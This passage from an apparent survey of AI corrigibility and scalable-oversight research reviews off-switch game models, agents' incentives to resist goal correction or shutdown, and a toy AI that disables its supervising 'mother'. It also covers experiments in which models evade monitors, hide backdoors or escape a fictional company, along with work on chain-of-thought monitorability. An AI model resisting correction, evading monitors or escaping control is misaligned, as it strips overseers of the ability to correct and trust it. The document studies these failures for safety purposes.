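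An agent that judges outcomes by its present utility function and foresees the effects of changing that function has reason to avoid any change that would make it pursue something else. It therefore has reason to keep a goal of accepting correction if it has one, but also to stop people from repairing its goals if they are wrong, which is the problem Soares and colleagues began with. All three patterns come from how the agent assigns value. Greater intelligence would make this last agent better at protecting its goals, whatever they were.

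### Giving deference priority

Designers can remove the threshold in the off-switch game by making the AI value deference itself. In the worked example, bypassing the human is worth 10(p + e − 1) more than deferring to her. With e = 5%, this is at most 0.5, so a bonus of 0.6 for deferring would keep the AI deferring no matter how accurate it became. But the bonus has to exceed anything the AI could gain by bypassing her, which is hard to ensure when the stakes vary.

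Soares and colleagues doubt that penalties for interference will work, because the agent still has reason to look for kinds of interference that the penalty does not cover. They compare such penalties to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. Thornley adds that training might make the agent averse only to the tricks that developers thought of, or too weakly averse to pass up an unusually good opportunity. These are strong practical objections, but neither proves that no design works.

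In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2019) constructs a safety layer for "arbitrarily advanced" utility maximisers and proves that it counteracts their incentive to resist changes to their goals. The layer also gives the agents reason to protect its main parts. The proof covers a large set of "non-hostile universes", and Holtman warns that forces in a hostile universe may be strong enough to break the layer.

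In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), Nayebi replaces the agent's single utility function with five, ranked in strict order of priority. They reward, in order, deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, limiting side effects and doing the task well, so no gain in the task can outweigh a loss of deference. Nayebi proves that such an agent is corrigible in the off-switch game with partial observation. He extends the guarantee to agents that act over many steps and create other agents, and bounds the probability of a violation when they have learned the five functions with small errors.

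This guarantee applies only to agents that still have the design. Nayebi shows by a reduction from the halting problem that if an attacker may have altered an agent, no algorithm can always tell whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. Engineers would face the same difficulty with a system that had rewritten itself in arbitrary ways without review. But Nayebi finds that corrigibility can be certified over a limited number of steps.

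Capability therefore matters in only some of these models. In the off-switch game, an agent has less reason to defer as its judgement and knowledge improve. The safe range of shutdown rewards also narrows as interference becomes easier. Thornley's theorems and the results on changing goals depend instead on how the agent's preferences are built, and apply to weak planners as well as strong ones. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) has a threshold that also depends on preferences. In its toy model, a "child" AI can disable the "mother" that supervises it, and does so if the reward for caring for her is less than about 0.82 times the reward for its own goal. The designers choose both rewards, so they can put the child on either side of the threshold without changing how capable it is.

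## Models of how oversight fails as the capability gap grows

A system that has reason to escape oversight may still be unable to. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimate how its chances of escaping change as the capability gap between it and its overseer grows. They had language models play games against each other as overseer and evader, and rated them on the Elo scale used to rank chess players.

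Elo ratings predict results from the difference between two players. If the overseer's rating is d points below the evader's, the overseer wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)).

The overseer therefore wins half the time when the ratings are equal, about 24% of the time when it is 200 points behind, 9% when it is 400 behind and 1% when it is 800 behind.

Each model has two ratings in every game, one for overseeing and one for evading, because it may be better at one than the other. For general ability, Engels and colleagues use a third rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. They acknowledge that this measure is imperfect, since it may partly reflect what people like rather than how intelligent a model is.

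### A floor and a ceiling

Engels and colleagues assume that skill at a game depends on general ability in three stages. Below some level g₁, a model cannot really play, and its rating stays at a floor. Between g₁ and a higher level g₂, its rating rises linearly with general ability. Above g₂, the rating stays at a ceiling because there is nothing left to learn. In noughts and crosses, for example, two perfect players always draw, however intelligent they are.

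Engels and colleagues first tested this on a counting game. Two players take turns adding between one and four to a running count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can always win by stopping at 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21. They asked models to write programs that play the game, and the results roughly matched the three stages. Once a model had found the winning strategy, greater general ability made no difference.

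### Four oversight games

The main experiments used fourteen models, from Llama 3.2 3B to ChatGPT-4o, although two of the games used only thirteen. Engels and colleagues fitted lines to the ratings and used those lines to predict how often oversight would succeed if the evader were 400 points ahead in general ability.

| Game | Overseer's task | How ratings change with general ability | Predicted success at a 400-point gap |
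|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the secret killer among six players | Both rise, the overseer's faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | The judge's rises, the debaters' stays flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Decide whether a program hides malicious behaviour | Both rise, the evader's faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | The overseer's rises, the evader's is nearly flat | 9.4% |

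Debate's 51.7% is far higher than the results for the other games, but it is hardly better than guessing, because a judge who tosses a coin is right half the time. On one of the four question sets that Engels and colleagues used, more capable judges did not do much better either.

In Backdoor Code, stronger evaders won more often because more of their altered programs worked. Among the programs that worked, overseers caught strong models' programs as often as weak models'. The steep line for evaders therefore reflects programming skill more than skill at concealment, and it might flatten once nearly all their programs work.

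The Wargames result provides little evidence about the effect of the capability gap. Since the evader's rating hardly depends on its general ability, an overseer that does badly against a much more capable evader would do about as badly against an equally capable one. A better overseer would help, whatever the size of the gap. A third model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, refereed these games, and stricter rules did not make stronger evaders win more often.

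### Chains of overseers

People might avoid a large capability gap by having a trusted system check a slightly stronger one, which would then check a stronger one still. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Smaller steps make each check easier but require more checks, all of which must succeed.

Suppose that both ratings rise by one point for every point of general ability, and that an overseer's rating is A points higher than that of an equally capable evader. If n equal steps cover a total gap of G points, each evader is G/n points more capable than its overseer. The chance that every check succeeds is

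[1 + 10^((G/n − A)/400)]^(−n).

For a gap of 800 points and an advantage of 400, this gives:

| Steps | Chance that each check succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 68% | 32% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 5 | 80% | 33% |
| 10 | 86% | 23% |
| 20 | 89% | 9% |

Four steps work best, and twenty work no better than one. Each check succeeds at most about 91% of the time, the overseer's chance against an evader of equal ability, so beyond a certain point extra steps only increase the risk of failure.

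When the overseers' advantage A is very large, each check fails with a small probability of about 10^((G/n − A)/400), where G is the capability gap and n is the number of steps. The total risk is about n times as large. Setting its derivative with respect to n to zero gives the best number of steps, n = G·ln(10)/400, or one step for every 174 points of the gap. For a gap of 1,500 points, the formula gives 8.6 steps.

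Engels and colleagues prove that a single step of oversight is best if overseers have no advantage over equally capable evaders. With a gap of 800 points, the chance of success falls from 1% with one step to 0.8% with two. Intermediate systems don't help if each is more likely to lose than to win.

Which side has the advantage can also change as general ability increases. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, overseers gain more from general ability than evaders do, so the best number of oversight steps rises with the capability gap. In Backdoor Code, evaders gain faster and eventually overtake the overseers. For that task, two steps are best over a limited range of gaps, and one step is best beyond it.

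The formula multiplies the chances as if the checks were independent, but Engels and colleagues acknowledge that errors in a real chain might compound or partly cancel. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) simulates chains in which one layer's corrected work feeds into the next. Corrections hide how poor the original work was, and the paper's measure of this masking rises from 1.77 to 2.20 over five layers. A chain of AI overseers might likewise rate a system as reliable when other overseers had been correcting its mistakes. The simulation shares the assumptions of the theory it tests, so it is weak evidence about real chains.

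Nested oversight also requires more than winning these games. An overseer wins by catching or stopping the evader, but the system it checked must then serve as a trustworthy overseer in the next step. If the overseer catches a dishonest system, people would still have to retrain or replace it, and the model does not cover whether they could.

The risk also adds up if people have to repeat the chain for every new generation. Engels and colleagues propose measuring this with a "control half life", the time it takes for the chance of still being in control to fall to 50%. If a new generation arrives every six months and oversight has a 10% chance of failing each time, the half-life is about three years and three months.

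### Choosing a threshold

In this model, the chance of successful oversight falls gradually as the capability gap grows and never reaches zero, so any threshold depends on what success rate people decide is enough. An overseer needs a rating equal to the evader's to win half its games, a lead of about 800 points to win 99% of them, and a lead of about 1,600 points to lose only one in 10,000. In the off-switch game, by contrast, the AI's best choice changes at an exact point.

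The gradual decline is partly built into the model, because the Elo formula cannot represent a sudden drop. If a future system found a way past every monitor at once, the fitted curves would not predict it. The experiments show no sharp threshold, but this is not evidence against one.

Ceilings on skill matter even more for the claim that oversight fails past some level of capability. If skill at evasion stops improving when the evader is 200 points ahead, the overseer wins 24% of its games against every stronger evader, including a superintelligence. But if the overseer reaches its ceiling first and evaders keep improving, its chance of winning approaches zero. The predictions at a 400-point gap assume that neither side reaches a ceiling.

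They also go beyond the data. The fourteen models had Arena ratings between 1103 and 1377, so no pair was more than 274 points apart. Nobody seems to have repeated the four games with the much stronger models released since. The evaders were also ordinary models following a prompt, and a model trained to deceive might have done better.

No human played as an overseer. People do not become more capable with each generation of AI, so a curve that rises with general ability doesn't describe them well. They can take more time, work in teams and use better tools, but they also get tired. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a program that passes doubtful actions to a human reviewer. Passing on too few lets dangerous actions go ahead without review, while passing on too many overloads the reviewer, who then approves them without proper thought. In this model, reviewing everything is therefore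 less safe than reviewing a well-chosen part. This result follows from an assumption about fatigue, not from measurements of real reviewers, and the limit depends on workload rather than the AI's capability.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. This definition does not compare human and AI abilities. Expertise, labour and monitoring tools help to close the gap, but a company can have plenty of these and still skip reviews to save money. Automating research could widen or narrow the gap.

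### When the overseer lacks information

Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, calculates how much missing information limits an overseer, however capable it is. The monitors in the study read a single conversation and have to decide whether an assistant has given a user someone else's data. Xu proves that

accuracy ≤ ½ + ½·TV,

where accuracy is the average of the monitor's success rates on clean and leaking conversations. TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two kinds of conversation look the same, so that any monitor can only guess, and 1 if they never overlap.

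Xu also tested nine language models on leaks that should have been easy to spot, such as a blood group given as a delivery address. A 20-line program caught them all without false alarms, but the models averaged 60.9%. Telling them what to check closed about three fifths of the shortfall. More capable models did not do detectably better, although nine models are too few to rule out a moderate effect. Monitors reached 90% when Xu gave them a second run with the other customer's data changed and a rule for comparing the two runs. On this task, overseers mainly needed better information and instructions.

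### The effort needed to keep a model safe

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, asks how much effort developers need to keep a model's failures below a fixed rate. For each kind of failure, Canale assumes the effort is a·N^α, where N measures the model's size or capability. If the safety budget grows in proportion to N, developers can keep up when α is below 1 but fall behind when it is above 1. When N grows tenfold, the effort grows about fourfold if α is 0.6 and sixteenfold if α is 1.2. Like the condition for runaway growth, this threshold is a value of an exponent, not a level of capability. The threshold changes if the budget grows at a different rate.

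Measurements so far are mixed. In public data on small text classifiers, Canale finds an exponent of 0.60 for the computing power needed to keep successful attacks below 10%. In Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the exponent is about −0.05 for correcting false answers and 0.48 for correcting harmful stated attitudes. It is 0.89 for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), but this estimate is too uncertain to show whether developers would keep up. Safety training that did not target a planted hidden behaviour failed to remove it at four of the five model sizes.

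Canale proves that extrapolating from small models can be too optimistic when several kinds of failure are added together. If the total effort is 100·N^0.5 + N^1.2, it grows with an exponent of about 0.51 near N = 1, where the first term dominates, but about 1.2 at N = 1,000,000. A researcher who had tested only small models would conclude that safety took relatively less effort as models grew. The same caution applies to Canale's own figures. Canale doesn't claim to know which case applies to today's most capable models.

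Canale also cites a preprint with evidence in the other direction. When overseers used a lie detector that caught 99% of lies, undetected deception fell from 34% in a Llama 3 model with one billion parameters to 14% in one with 405 billion. The trend held only for detectors that caught at least 80% of lies.

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) models a race between research on capability and research on oversight. In one version, oversight ability S grows at the rate θA/S, where A is the AI's capability and θ is the share of research labour spent on oversight. If A grows exponentially and θ stays constant, S eventually grows as the square root of A, so a hundredfold gain in capability brings a tenfold gain in oversight. The ratio S/A then falls towards zero, but the paper states that using this ratio to measure whether oversight is adequate is an assumption.

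### Reports on current systems

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and overseers can read this chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, note that Google DeepMind says Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than earlier models, though its reasoning is still legible. They find that developers use different tests, which makes it hard to compare models across companies.

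These reports are good evidence that a monitoring method can get worse from one model to the next, but they cannot locate a capability threshold, because other things changed too. Astra's reported design, which OpenAI has not fully confirmed, would let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), safety experts worried that other companies would copy this design and take it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Training matters too, since *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) finds that whether reasoning becomes easier to monitor during training depends strongly on the data.

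Smaller models can show the opposite trend. In *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, Xin (2026) had models track letters being swapped between boxes and changed one step of their written reasoning. The smallest Qwen3 models followed the altered step to its wrong conclusion less than a fifth of the time, but the largest, with 14 billion parameters, did so at least 97% of the time. So the larger models depended more on their written reasoning, at least on a task they could not do without it. Xin also cites a benchmark on which more capable models tended to be harder to monitor.

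Google DeepMind has proposed a threshold beyond which ordinary oversight is not enough. It argues that a misaligned AI could cause severe harm only if it understood its own situation and could act as stealthily as the most skilled humans, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro falls short. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) finds that DeepMind has not established that such stealth is necessary. For example, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers in July 2024 without anyone trying to hide anything.
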